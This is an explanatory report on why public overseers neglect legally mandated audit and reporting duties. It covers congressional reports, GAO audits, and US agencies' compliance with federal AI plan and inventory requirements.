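# Mandatory audit and reporting duties that overseers neglect, and how they can be enforced

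## What these duties are and how they go unperformed

New York City's charter requires a small city body, the Equal Employment Practices Commission, to audit the employment practices of every city agency at least once every four years. From 2013 to 2016 it failed to audit 27 of the 141 agencies, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Follow-Up Audit on the Equal Employment Practices Commission's Compliance* (2025). The commission has since caught up.

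Legislatures create many duties like this one. A law requires a public body to inspect, audit, report or publish, usually by a stated time, and the body may do so promptly, late, badly or never. Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, searched the statutes of all fifty American states and found provisions that may require some 47,000 reports, not counting audits and inspections. Lawmakers are now writing the same kind of duty into laws on artificial intelligence, so the record of the older duties is some guide to how well the newer ones will be performed.

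### Duties, powers and who owes what to whom

An overseer is a public body, such as a regulator, an audit commission or a ministry, that the law requires to supervise others. A regulatee is a company, public agency or other body that an overseer supervises. In New York, for example, the commission is the overseer and the city's agencies are the regulatees.

A duty is an act that the law says a body "shall" perform, and a power is an act that it "may" perform. A regulator with only a power to inspect factories can go ten years without inspecting them and break no law, but one with a duty to inspect them annually is in breach after a year. Not every sentence containing "shall" imposes a duty, however. *EURO-5K* (2026), a benchmark for software that identifies reporting obligations in European Union law, counts a sentence saying that member states "shall submit annual reports" as an obligation.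 It excludes "Reports shall include X", which only describes the contents of a report required by another sentence.

Most of these duties are either reporting duties or audit duties. A reporting duty requires the overseer to send or publish specified information by a set time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), a typical American reporting requirement specifies what the report must contain, which official must submit it, who receives it, when it is due, and whether it recurs. An audit duty requires the overseer to examine a body against a standard, or have someone else do so, and to record the result. It is usually more demanding, because the overseer needs access to another body's records and enough staff to review them.

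These duties depend on one another. The regulated party must give the overseer information, and the overseer must supervise and report on that work to the legislature. For example, according to GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, American law requires each agency to report its international agreements to the State Department, which must report them to Congress. If an agency doesn't report an agreement, the State Department can't pass it on, and the agency's omission leaves a gap in the State Department's reporting to Congress.

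Some laws add a second-tier audit, in which another public body examines the overseer's own performance. The New York finding came from one of these audits. The city charter requires the New York City Comptroller to audit some aspect of every city agency, including the commission, at least once every four years. A second-tier duty can fail along with the duty it checks. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 law that ordered a strategy for surface transportation security inspectors within 180 days and ordered the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, to review that strategy within 180 days of its submission. The review therefore has no deadline until the strategy is submitted.

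An overseer may also have to audit the bodies it reports to. The New York commission sends its annual report to the Mayor and the City Council, who also appoint its members, and New York City Council (2020) lists both the Mayor's office and the Council among the agencies the commission must audit.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose that a law orders a dam inspectorate to examine every large dam each year and to send the results to a ministry by 31 March. It can go wrong in four ways:

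- Not performed: no inspector goes near the dam that year.
- Performed late: the results due in March reach the ministry the following winter.
- Performed in form only: the inspector copies out last year's checklist and signs it.
- Performed but unused: the report describes a crack in the spillway, and nobody at the ministry opens it.

A clerk can catch the first two failures by checking a calendar. The third, called formal compliance, doesn't show up in a filing log. Catching it takes someone who reads the document and knows what a real inspection would have found. Ho and colleagues surveyed state agencies about their own reports, and a Maryland employee said that one "technically meets the statute but not the spirit of the law's intent".

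In the last case the overseer has done its job and the fault lies with the recipient, though it is hard to blame any individual reader. Ho and colleagues counted 1,503 reports, totaling about 41,900 pages, in Maryland's legislative catalogue for fiscal year 2023. They estimated that one person would need between 140 and 558 hours to read them, and the legislature sits for 13 weeks. In California they found a quarterly report on jet fuel that takes 22 staff hours and $2,251 to produce each time, and that people download five times a year. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since five readers may be enough if one of them sets the budget, but legislatures seldom collect a better one.

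The categories overlap. If a report on a spending programme arrives after legislators have voted on renewing it, the report is formally late, but it was no more use to them in that vote than one never written.

### Why compliance is hard to measure

Measuring what share of its duties a body performs requires a complete list of what it owes, a record of what it delivered, and a key for matching entries between the two. The United States Congress lacks a finished version of any of these. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2020 that it knew of no search method that would yield an exact count of the reports due to Congress. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) compared the House Clerk's list of reporting duties with the public repository where agencies deposit reports, and found gaps in both. The analysts' own software also temporarily left out 47 duties,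 including every one that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission owes, because it skipped six pages of the Clerk's PDF that were set in a different orientation from the rest.

An invented example shows how much the count of missing reports depends on the list of required ones. A state's official register lists 100 reports due for the year, and the state archive holds 45 of them. An analyst then learns that 20 of the missing reports were due only after events that never happened. A search of the statutes finds 50 more duties that the register omits, and the archive holds reports for 5 of these. A committee clerk then finds 15 of the missing reports in her email.

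| What the analyst counts | Delivered | Owed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the register | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| Leaving out the 20 conditional reports | 45 | 80 | 56% |
| Adding the 50 duties that the register omits | 50 | 130 | 38% |
| Adding the 15 reports in the clerk's email | 65 | 130 | 50% |

The agencies' behavior is the same from the first row to the last. Real denominators vary by more than this. The Clerk's list has 3,297 entries, while Ho and colleagues identified 8,652 federal reporting requirements by running their search software over the United States Code. The same number of delivered reports would give a rate more than two and a half times as high on the shorter list as on the longer one.

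In California, the estimated share of missing reports also depends on what counts as missing. Ho and colleagues estimate that agencies may never have filed about 30 percent of the state's ongoing, recurring reports. They also cite counts by the news outlet CalMatters, which found that more than 70 percent of the reports due in the year to February 2024 had not reached the legislature's lawyers, and neither had 84 percent of those due between January and early December 2024. These figures are consistent because CalMatters counted a report as missing even if it was only a week overdue, whereas the 30 percent leaves out any report that an agency filed years ago and then abandoned.

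The 30 percent figure is uncertain, according to a footnote in its source. California's database holds only the requirements that the legislature's lawyers know about, and it drops one-time reports a year after they first fall due. An agency may also have finished a report and sent it somewhere else, which would make the true figure lower.

More generally, the absence of a public record does not prove that nobody did the work. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review that searched public records and could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal requirements on AI. Agencies may have met some of the others, for example by appointing an official or writing a plan, without putting anything online. Where the law requires publication, however, a thorough search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence of a breach.

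One document can satisfy several reporting duties. California's housing department publishes a 163-page annual report that, by its own account, also satisfies twenty-three other reporting requirements. Some duties also depend on events that outsiders cannot see. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a law requiring the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to notify Congress "whenever" he or she determines that a new appeals system needs legislative changes. If Congress hears nothing, the Secretary may have made no such determination or may have failed to report one.

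Companies with these duties are also hard to count. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), a study of how data brokers comply with California privacy law, points out that the law leaves brokers to decide for themselves whether they have to register. A regulator that relies on companies to identify themselves does not have a full list of those the law covers.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures rarely check on the duties they impose. One explanation is neglect. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, offered a more charitable one that political scientists still debate. They distinguished two styles of oversight. In a "police patrol" the legislature examines a sample of agencies on its own initiative, looking for violations. In a "fire alarm" system it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain about an agency, and it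 acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms. Patrols spend time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and because statutes often state their goals vaguely, a patrolling legislator may not recognise a violation until someone it has hurt complains. On this view, Congress may still be overseeing agencies substantially even when it holds few inspections.

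*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines when such a system informs anyone. A legislator can learn what an agency is doing by watching it directly, reading its own report, or listening to a knowledgeable third party. Watching takes a lot of time and effort, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating. The agency knows the most but may not want to share it. Listening to a third party takes little effort, but the third party has its own interests and may mislead her. The paper concludes that delegation amounts to abdication only if legislators cannot learn enough to tell helpful conduct from harmful conduct, and that the remedy is to design institutions around the motives of whoever supplies the information.

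The theory fits agencies that act wrongly better than agencies that fail to act. A business that loses its licence unfairly knows who did it and will complain. When an auditor skips an agency, an employee there whom a proper audit would have helped has no way of knowing it, and so does not complain. An overseer's own reports are a weak substitute for complaints, because an overseer that is behind on its work has an obvious reason to describe its position favourably. The New York commission wrongly stated in its annual reports for 2015 and 2016 that it had met its mandate or was able to. The error came to light only when another office, the Comptroller's, checked.

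### Candidate explanations

Why, then, do overseers leave duties undone? Five explanations come up again and again, and they predict different things.

The most familiar explanation is a lack of staff or money. Ho and colleagues count a more than 400 percent increase in California's reporting requirements since 2000, and the state's civil service has grown nowhere near as fast. Some Maryland officials told the researchers they had no funding for an employee to do the work. Staff may also lack training. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on AI in federal grantmaking, cites a review by Lawrence, Cui and Ho in which nearly half of agencies left known uses of machine learning out of an early federal inventory, with untrained staff and tight resources among the likely obstacles. If this explanation is right, agencies should perform more of their duties when they have more money, and should keep performing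 cheap duties when they neglect expensive ones. Costs vary enough to check this, since a report can cost anywhere from $102 to about $871,700 a year within a single California agency.

Vague wording may also explain why some duties go unperformed. A body will struggle to meet a deadline if it and its auditor interpret the deadline differently. The New York commission and the Comptroller, for example, disagreed about which four years made up a cycle. But vagueness can also be an excuse for a body that would have missed the deadline anyway, and whether the body complies after someone clarifies the rule helps distinguish the two cases. Specific duties are also easier to enforce in court.

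Agencies also face little consequence for neglecting these duties. Ho and colleagues write that an agency that fails to produce a report risks a legislative hearing at most, and they think that threat carries little practical weight. Congress sometimes imposes a stronger consequence by restricting money. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018, it barred the Army from spending more than half of that year's money for upgrading the M113, an armoured vehicle, until the Army had submitted its strategy for the upgrade. If consequences matter, agencies should perform duties with money tied to them in this way visibly more reliably than other duties.

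A fourth possibility, which follows from the fire-alarm theory, is that nobody suffers a harm that they can both notice and complain about. Laws that require reports rarely give anyone a right to sue over a missing one. A lack of complainants is different from a lack of consequences, because a duty may carry a stiff penalty that no one ever has occasion to invoke, and people may complain often about a neglected duty that carries no penalty.

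Finally, the overseer may have decided that the duty is not worth performing. Staff at four Maryland agencies marked nearly 20 percent of their combined reports for elimination or consolidation. Their judgment may be biased, since they have to write the reports, but they defended other reports as the only source of important information.

This last explanation is hard to tell from the first by looking at a list of missing reports. An agency with too little money will presumably drop the work it values least, so both causes leave the same gaps. The difference shows only when the agency gets the money and either resumes the missing work or doesn't.

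## Reports that United States agencies owe to Congress

Congress orders reports through individual clauses in laws about other subjects. The Congressional Research Service searched the laws of the 115th Congress (2017–2018) and found 3,359 reporting requirements. More than half were in four large acts, two that funded the government and two that set defence policy. Some requirements oblige an agency to notify Congress of a decision, and others call for a summary of past work, a plan or a study. Legislators can add them easily and can use them to settle disagreements. For example, members who disagree about giving an official a new power may grant it on condition that the official reports on its use. Requirements in funding acts generally lapse at the end of the fiscal year, but many of the others recur with no end date.

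Most of these requirements name particular committees as recipients, rather than Congress as a whole. The choice of recipient affects whether the duty appears on the official list.

### The Clerk's list and the public repository

The Clerk of the House, the chamber's record-keeper, publishes that list each year under a House rule. The latest edition, the Clerk of the House's *Reports to Be Made to Congress* (2026), runs to 476 pages and gives each report's subject, the law that requires it, and when Congress should expect it. The timing is often too vague to identify a due date. GAO, for example, owes reports "as appropriate", "periodically" and "from time to time". The list still includes one-off reports that were due in December 2018, June 2019 and July 2021, and it has no column showing whether they were delivered.

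The Clerk reads the House rule as covering only reports that a law addresses to the House or the Senate. The Clerk's document therefore omits many thousands of reports that go straight to committees, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach*. Congress seems to expect the document to include them, since the *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* describes it as covering reports to committees and subcommittees too.

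Deliveries were even harder to trace than duties. Agencies posted some reports on their own websites and left others off. The daily Congressional Record noted the arrival of reports addressed to a whole chamber, but not of those that went directly to committees, according to OMB's *Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act Implementation Guidance* (2023). (OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, is the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets.)

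Congress tried to fix this in December 2022 with the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act. An agency still sends its report to Congress, but between 30 and 60 days later it must also deposit a copy with the Government Publishing Office (GPO), which puts it in a public repository. Deposits began in October 2023. The act has large exceptions. Federal News Network reported that agencies need not deposit reports meant for the appropriations, armed services or intelligence committees. GPO announced in 2026 that the repository held more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies, twice as many as in October 2024.

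The Act also requires a public table that separates reports deposited on time from late ones. Its usefulness is limited because it omits reports that agencies never deposit. GPO lists only the reports it has received and relies on agencies for the due dates.

### Matching what agencies owe to what they deposited

Dave Zvenyach, a government technology specialist, made the comparison of list and repository mentioned earlier. He was working for the American Governance Institute, which campaigns for better tracking of these reports and which showed early results to a congressional working group in June 2026, as the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026) records. His slides, the Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA?*, set out the method. (The CMRA is the 2022 Act.)

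He first extracted the list's 3,297 entries and obtained GPO's records of 1,057 deposited reports. The two sets shared no identifier. The 2022 Act provides for one, but the Clerk's list has no field for it.

He first tried to match deposited reports to entries on the list by their legal citations. Software paired a report with an entry if both cited the same law, and he used language models to decide borderline cases. This worked when both cited the law in the same way, but most deposits had too little citation data to compare, so the method matched only 22 percent of the filings.

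For the next attempt he reversed the question, giving a language model one deposited report at a time with every entry for that agency and asking which entry the report answered. Software then checked the answer for shared citations, shared words and the right agency. In a further pass, he let the model look at other agencies' entries, because the list sometimes places a duty under the wrong agency. For example, one report from the agency that runs Medicare is listed under the Social Security Administration.

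This raised the total to 659 of the 1,057 filings, or 62 percent. Several filings often answered the same entry, presumably because many reports recur, so the 659 filings covered only 266 of the 3,297 entries. Another 395 filings matched nothing on the Clerk's list. (The two counts leave three filings unexplained.)

Those 395 filings represent 298 separate duties that may be missing from the list. The evidence is fairly strong for 68 of them, because the filing cites a law that appears nowhere on the list. Zvenyach read eight such laws in full, and six explicitly required a report to a committee. This is consistent with the Clerk's reading of the House rule, so many of these omissions are probably deliberate. For another 58 duties, the software may have missed a match, and the remaining 172 had no citation to check.

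So about 8 percent of the entries on the list have at least one deposit. The Congressional Data Coalition has also published a higher figure, "less than 1/3", but this divides the number of filings by the number of duties, as if each filing fulfilled a different duty.

Agencies do not necessarily skip the other 92 percent of their reports, because some entries never required a deposit. The repository did not yet exist when the 2018 and 2021 reports were due, and many other entries require a report only if some event occurs. Defense Department officials said that 35 percent of their reports to Congress have unknown or uncertain dates for this reason, according to GAO's *Federal Reports* (2017).

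The matches can also be wrong. Of the 659 matches, 426 depend on the language model's choice, and Zvenyach lists checking them as remaining work. When he used a model to identify from memory the law that required a given report, it was right in one of the eight cases he checked, so he stopped using it that way.

More importantly, the study measures deposits with the Government Publishing Office (GPO). An agency that sent its report to the Senate but didn't deposit it with GPO broke the 2022 Act but met its older duty to report to Congress.

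The finding about deposits is probably sound despite these problems. Even if the software was wrong about all 298 unmatched duties and each of them is on the list, deposits would cover only 564 entries, or 17 percent. For half of the entries within the Act's scope to have a deposit, about two-thirds of the list would have to fall outside it. That is possible, since many entries are conditional or long expired. But Zvenyach also counted under strict and broad readings of the Act, and under all of them most duties that plausibly required a deposit had none. The share of reports that agencies never wrote remains unknown.

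### What GAO found by reading the reports

GAO has better evidence about a much smaller number of duties, because its auditors asked agencies for the reports and read them.

The 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act of 2018, or IDEA Act, required agencies to improve their websites in eight ways, such as making them searchable and mobile-friendly, and to report on their progress every December from 2019 to 2023. These reports went to OMB and the public rather than to Congress, though the Act also required one report to Congress. For *Digital Experience* (2024), GAO collected five years of reports from 24 of the largest agencies, which had submitted 84 of the 120 due. GAO then searched the last two years' reports for any mention of progress on each of the eight items, a total of 192 items a year across the 24 agencies.

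| Reports due in December | Agencies that reported | Items addressed | Items left out of a report | Items with no report at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 84 | 28 | 80 |
| 2023 | 18 | 109 | 35 | 48 |

Nearly all of the increase from 84 items to 109 came from four more agencies submitting reports. Among the agencies that reported, the share of items addressed barely changed, from 75 percent in 2022 to 76 percent in 2023.

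Only the missing reports are clear breaches of the IDEA Act, which didn't require every report to cover all eight items. Agencies blamed the Act's lack of detail and OMB's loose guidance for their poor results, according to Nextgov's *Agencies have struggled to meet IDEA Act requirements, watchdog finds*. OMB issued fuller guidance in September 2023, three months before the final reports were due, but it made little difference to them.

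The Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act of 2019, or GAO-IG Act, produced better results. It requires agencies to report, alongside their annual budget requests, on the recommendations from GAO and their own inspectors general that they haven't yet carried out. For GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023), GAO and the inspectors general each assessed the same 24 agencies, and GAO's analysts resolved any differences. All 24 had reported something, 20 had included the elements that the auditors checked, and 16 of those 20 had also followed the submission rules. Most of the agencies that broke the submission rules had not sent copies to GAO and their inspector general, some because they assumed that publishing the report was enough.

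The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had found less compliance two budgets earlier. Its *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations* judged 4 of 19 agencies fully compliant by fiscal year 2022, 10 partly compliant and 5 not compliant. Agencies may have improved in between, since the Defense, Interior and Labor departments failed every part of POGO's test and later included everything GAO looked for. But POGO also graded more strictly. The Department of Health and Human Services got only partial credit for a 672-page report because it explained a mismatch with its inspector general's list in one general statement instead of item by item. GAO left such mismatches out of its score because it couldn't tell agencies that had none from agencies that hadn't looked.

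Six of the 24 agencies sent no IDEA Act report in 2023, yet all of them reported under the GAO-IG Act with that year's budget requests. A likely reason is that agencies have a strong incentive to submit those requests. This is weak evidence because the two laws differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that agencies perform duties more reliably when those duties are tied to funding.

GAO's *Improper Payments* (2026) points to a different cause, incomplete guidance. Agencies estimated that in fiscal year 2025 they made $186 billion in improper payments, which are payments that should not have been made or were made in the wrong amount. A 2019 law requires agencies that don't comply with its rules on these payments to report every year to Congress and GAO, but OMB's guidance on the law does not tell them to file that report. An official who works from the guidance rather than the statute may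 fail to file the report because they don't know it is required.

The same law adds duties when a programme stays out of compliance for several consecutive years, and agencies have mostly performed them. GAO examined seven agencies with programmes whose estimated rate of improper payments was at least 10 percent for two or more consecutive years. All four agencies with programmes in their fourth year of non-compliance had reported to Congress and OMB. Of the six with programmes in their third year, four had submitted what the law required, while the Labor and Treasury departments missed the deadline and the Treasury did not report to GAO. Five of the seven agencies lacked adequate written procedures for tracking these duties. GAO recommended that OMB correct its guidance, and OMB did not comment.

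GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) found that Congress did not adequately record which reports it had received and that nobody followed up late ones. Several organisations handled the requirements with little or no coordination. The new repository deals with part of the recording problem, but follow-up is still missing, and courts seldom make up for it. The American Governance Institute is still asking for GPO to check that it has received every report due.

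### Whether the missing reports are worth having

Some of these reports are probably not worth writing. The customs service had to report on its enforcement of a ban on dog and cat fur, and it had found one violation in five years. The State Department still owed a report on peacekeeping in Kosovo that it considered obsolete. An official who quietly drops such a report to do something useful arguably serves the public better than one who writes it.

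Congress ended many recurring reports at once with the Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995. The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, a law on how agencies plan and measure their work, gave agencies a standing procedure for proposing cuts, which OMB coordinates. GAO counted 523 new proposals on the 2012, 2014 and 2016 lists, and 72 percent of them sought to eliminate a report entirely. From a sample of 133, GAO estimated that about two-thirds of the justifications called the report useless, obsolete or duplicative. Congress was slow to respond. In 2014 it eliminated or modified 51 requirements, 34 of which had been proposed through this procedure, and in 2016 agencies resubmitted 265 earlier proposals.

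Obsolescence probably doesn't explain most of the missing reports, because agencies have named fairly few reports as obsolete. In 2012 OMB told agencies to nominate at least 10 percent of their reports, and 18 of the 35 that took part fell short. The President's 2024 budget listed 53 reports, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2024). Even all 523 earlier proposals would amount to only 16 percent of the entries on the Clerk's current list, whereas 92 percent of those entries have no deposit.

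This comparison is rough. The proposals include some reports that the Clerk's list would leave out, and they probably understate how many reports agencies consider useless. White House officials removed some nominations because they wanted the reports to continue, and an agency may be reluctant to tell a committee that nobody needs a report the committee ordered.

The reports that GAO audited are harder to dismiss as obsolete. The IDEA Act was only a year old when its first reports fell due, and reports on programmes that may be misspending a tenth of their money are still relevant. Obsolescence also doesn't explain why an agency would write a report and send it to Congress but not deposit it, since most of the work is done by then.

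The deposit rate is as low as 8 percent partly because obsolete reporting requirements stay on the Clerk's list and count as missing every year. That part of the shortfall is a fault in the list rather than in what agencies do. For example, the Defense Department asked Congress to repeal one reporting requirement because there was no evidence that the event triggering it had ever happened.

OMB itself decided that one of its duties wasn't worth performing as written. The 2010 law required it to review unnecessary reports every year and to publish the proposals in the President's budget. OMB ran the review every other year, partly because it thought reporting requirements changed too little to justify more, and it put the proposals on a website. The congressional staff GAO interviewed didn't know they were there. In 2012 OMB asked Congress to make the review biennial. Congress didn't change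 the law, but OMB kept to its two-year schedule. It may well have been right about how often the review was needed, but that was for Congress to decide. By 2017 OMB was promising to return to an annual review.

The *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* leaves that decision with Congress. Each agency must now list its recurring reports in its budget documents, mark the outdated ones and recommend what to do about them. It must keep submitting all of them in the meantime. Complete lists would give Congress much of the inventory it has never had. So far, according to the Congressional Data Coalition, agencies publish the reports they consider outdated or duplicative but keep their lists of everything they owe private. The Act also requires agencies to list only recurring reports "submitted by the agency", which, read literally, lets an agency leave out any report it has stopped submitting.

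## AI plans and inventories that federal agencies had to publish

An outsider can rarely tell whether an agency sent a committee its report. Three measures on artificial intelligence from 2019 and 2020 made checking easier because they ordered agencies to post documents on their own websites. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) reviews whether agencies posted those documents and is the source of the "fewer than 40 percent" figure mentioned earlier.

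### What the three measures ordered

Executive Order 13,859, which President Trump signed in February 2019, mostly concerned AI in the wider economy. (An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies.) The order told OMB to write a memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI. Each agency with regulatory powers then had to publish a plan listing the statutes that let it regulate AI, the information on AI it collected from companies, and any new rules it was considering.

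Executive Order 13,960, issued in December 2020, required federal agencies to inventory their own uses of AI every year, share the inventories with other agencies and publish them. The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the independent regulators. It also excluded sensitive uses, research, and AI built into common commercial products.

Congress passed the AI in Government Act in the same month. The act ordered OMB to write a second memorandum, on how agencies should buy and use AI. Agencies had 180 days from the memorandum's publication to post plans for following it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the government's hiring rules, had to create a job category for AI work and estimate how many AI staff each agency needed.

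### How the researchers checked

Lawrence and colleagues listed every line in the three texts where a federal body "shall" do something, and counted 45 requirements. Some had a deadline, some had none, and some were ongoing instructions that called for no specific product, such as treating AI as a research priority. In October and November 2022, they searched public records for evidence that each had been carried out. Where the wording was unclear, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

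They then searched separately for the plans and the inventories, and had to work out for themselves which agencies were required to publish each. Plans were required of "implementing agencies" that a White House committee was to designate. The researchers asked a member of the committee which agencies these were and got no answer, so they settled on 41 that plausibly had regulatory powers. For the inventories, they removed the exempt agencies from an official directory of 278, which left 220. They looked for each document at the web address the government had prescribed, through a general web search, on the agency's own site and in the government's AI library.

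### What they found in 2022

The study's summary table seems to have two of its column headings swapped. As printed, it shows agencies carrying out 67 percent of the AI in Government Act, while the text says that they met none of the Act's four requirements with deadlines. With the headings put right, the percentages imply these counts:

| Measure | Requirements | Verified as done | Not done | Could not tell |
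|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13,859 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Executive Order 13,960 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

So 27 percent of the requirements were verified as done, and "fewer than 40 percent," though true, suggests a higher share. (The text gives 11 rather than 12, which leaves one requirement unaccounted for.) More than half of the requirements are in the last column. Agencies did much of their work late. OMB's memorandum on regulating AI, for example, came out about 16 months after its deadline.

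A year and a half after the plans were due, only 5 of the 41 agencies had posted one. The Department of Health and Human Services identified four regulatory actions it was planning and 11 statutes that let it regulate AI. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan.

Of the 220 agencies, 168 (76 percent) had not published an AI inventory. Many of these may have had no AI to list, and neither the order nor the guidance specified whether such agencies had to report that. The researchers therefore used an earlier survey that had identified agencies using machine learning, conducted for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The most telling figure is that 23 of the 49 agencies with a known use had no inventory, since none of them could claim never to have used AI.

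The published inventories had gaps too. Customs and Border Protection had built a public website about its system for matching travellers' faces against stored photographs, but its parent department's inventory omitted the system.

### What the public record missed

GAO could ask agencies for documents they had never posted. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported on an audit of 23 large civilian agencies and the offices that were supposed to guide them.

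The audit shows that Lawrence and colleagues were wrong, or at least too harsh, about one requirement. They list as unmet OPM's duty to send Congress a plan for the new job category by May 2021. According to GAO, OPM delivered the plan in December 2021, seven months late but almost a year before the researchers searched. They counted other late documents as done, so presumably they never saw this one.

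The audit also changes how to interpret the finding that 88 percent of agencies had no regulatory plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told the auditors that it had designated 14 of the 23 as implementing agencies, but it had not told the agencies. Its officials thought that agencies with a member on the committee should have known.

Only six implementing agencies among GAO's 23 said they had powers to regulate AI, and two of them (Health and Human Services, and Justice) had written a plan. That is a third, compared with 12 percent in the study. Four of the five agencies whose plans the researchers found told GAO that they had no such powers, and two of those four weren't on OSTP's list. So most of the agencies in the study's numerator probably didn't have to write a plan, and its denominator surely included many more such agencies.

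The compliance rate is still poor by GAO's count. But GAO treated the duty as not applicable to any agency that reported having no powers over AI, so an agency could avoid being counted as noncompliant by reporting that it had none. The audit also left out nearly all the independent regulators, some of which may have owed plans.

Such statements can mislead. In 2023 the Small Business Administration told GAO that it had no AI uses, and GAO recorded the inventory requirement as not applicable. But the agency's officials had spoken publicly about using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes, and in 2024 Senator Joni Ernst wrote to ask why it hadn't reported this, according to ExecutiveGov. The agency kept an internal inventory that year but didn't publish one until March 2026. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agency officials said they could not determine what had happened in the missing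 years because staff had left and records were lacking.

### Staff, leadership or wording

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a lack of expertise, committed leadership and personnel, made worse by unclear wording about which agencies and software the rules covered. They also allowed for other possible causes, such as agencies doubting that an order signed by an outgoing president would last, or seeing AI paperwork as remote from their main work.

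The explanation based on wording holds up well, and OSTP's undisclosed list is a very clear example. The problem continued after the audit because OSTP rejected GAO's recommendation to tell the agencies concerned. According to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*, OSTP argued that the order required it to choose the agencies but not to inform them.

The evidence on staffing is more mixed. Of the four agencies that admitted to having regulatory powers but no plan, only the Interior Department blamed a shortage of resources. The Agriculture Department said its AI work was mostly internal research, Homeland Security had set up a working group, and Transportation's draft was waiting for other agencies to review it. That draft reached OMB in April 2024, almost three years late. These are the agencies' own accounts, and an official may prefer to say that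 a plan is under review than to admit that the agency has nobody who can write it.

The researchers first released their results in December 2022 as *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Transportation Department, then posted an inventory or an explanation. By September 2023, 18 of the 23 agencies GAO reviewed had public inventories, and the other five claimed some exemption or had nothing they would publish. Agencies can hardly have transformed their workforces in nine months, but the paper had publicly listed those that were late, and Congress had made the inventory a statutory duty. Because both happened in the same month, it is impossible to say which mattered more.

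Posting an inventory is much easier than making it complete and accurate, however. Fifteen of the 20 inventories that GAO examined were incomplete or inaccurate. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they weren't AI. Agencies attributed such problems to staff errors and differing readings of the instructions, among other things, so skill may affect the quality of an inventory more than whether an agency posts one.

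### A memorandum that OMB had not written

OMB was largely responsible for one of the gaps that Lawrence and colleagues found. The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue a memorandum on buying and using AI by the autumn of 2021, but OMB had not issued it by November 2023 and gave GAO no date for finishing it. Agencies had 180 days from the memorandum's release to publish their plans, so the plans were not yet due. GAO therefore marked that duty as pending for all the agencies, whereas Lawrence and colleagues had counted it as a missed deadline.

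On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. OMB published a draft memorandum within weeks and the final one in March 2024. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 55 agencies had published a plan or a written statement about their AI use, though the level of detail varied a good deal. Stanford RegLab reports that 19 of the 24 largest agencies had posted a plan by the deadline.

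OMB held up agencies' AI plans for two and a half years, so the delay is hard to attribute simply to agencies being unable to write them. OMB also oversees how other agencies carry out these rules, and nobody in the executive branch below the President could hurry it.

Agencies faced less pressure to meet older duties. By July 2024, GAO had closed as implemented four of the 35 recommendations in its 2023 report. One of the four concerned a public roadmap of future AI guidance, which the 2020 order had required OMB to produce. OMB argued that the new executive order made the roadmap unnecessary because it listed tasks and dates, and GAO accepted the order as a substitute. A year later the total was still four, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

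### The inventories since 2023

The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, part of that year's defence authorisation law, requires agencies to publish their inventories every year. OMB still sets the details, which have changed with the administration. In 2024 agencies had to flag any use of AI that controlled or significantly influenced decisions affecting people's rights or safety. An April 2025 memorandum narrowed this to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision.

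The change removed some uses from closer scrutiny. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their flag, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses. Eight others gained a flag, and most of the uses that already had one kept it.

OMB also clarified one ambiguity in the original order, its exclusion of AI in common commercial products. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) says that listing every instance of off-the-shelf AI would be impracticable, but it still requires agencies to certify each year that they use such AI.

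The 2025 inventories were late. Under an internal schedule, agencies were due to submit them to OMB by 4 November and publish them by 2 December, but the first date fell during a government shutdown, FedScoop reported. OMB released the combined list on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, including 445 that the agencies classed as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Almost half of the high-impact uses belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

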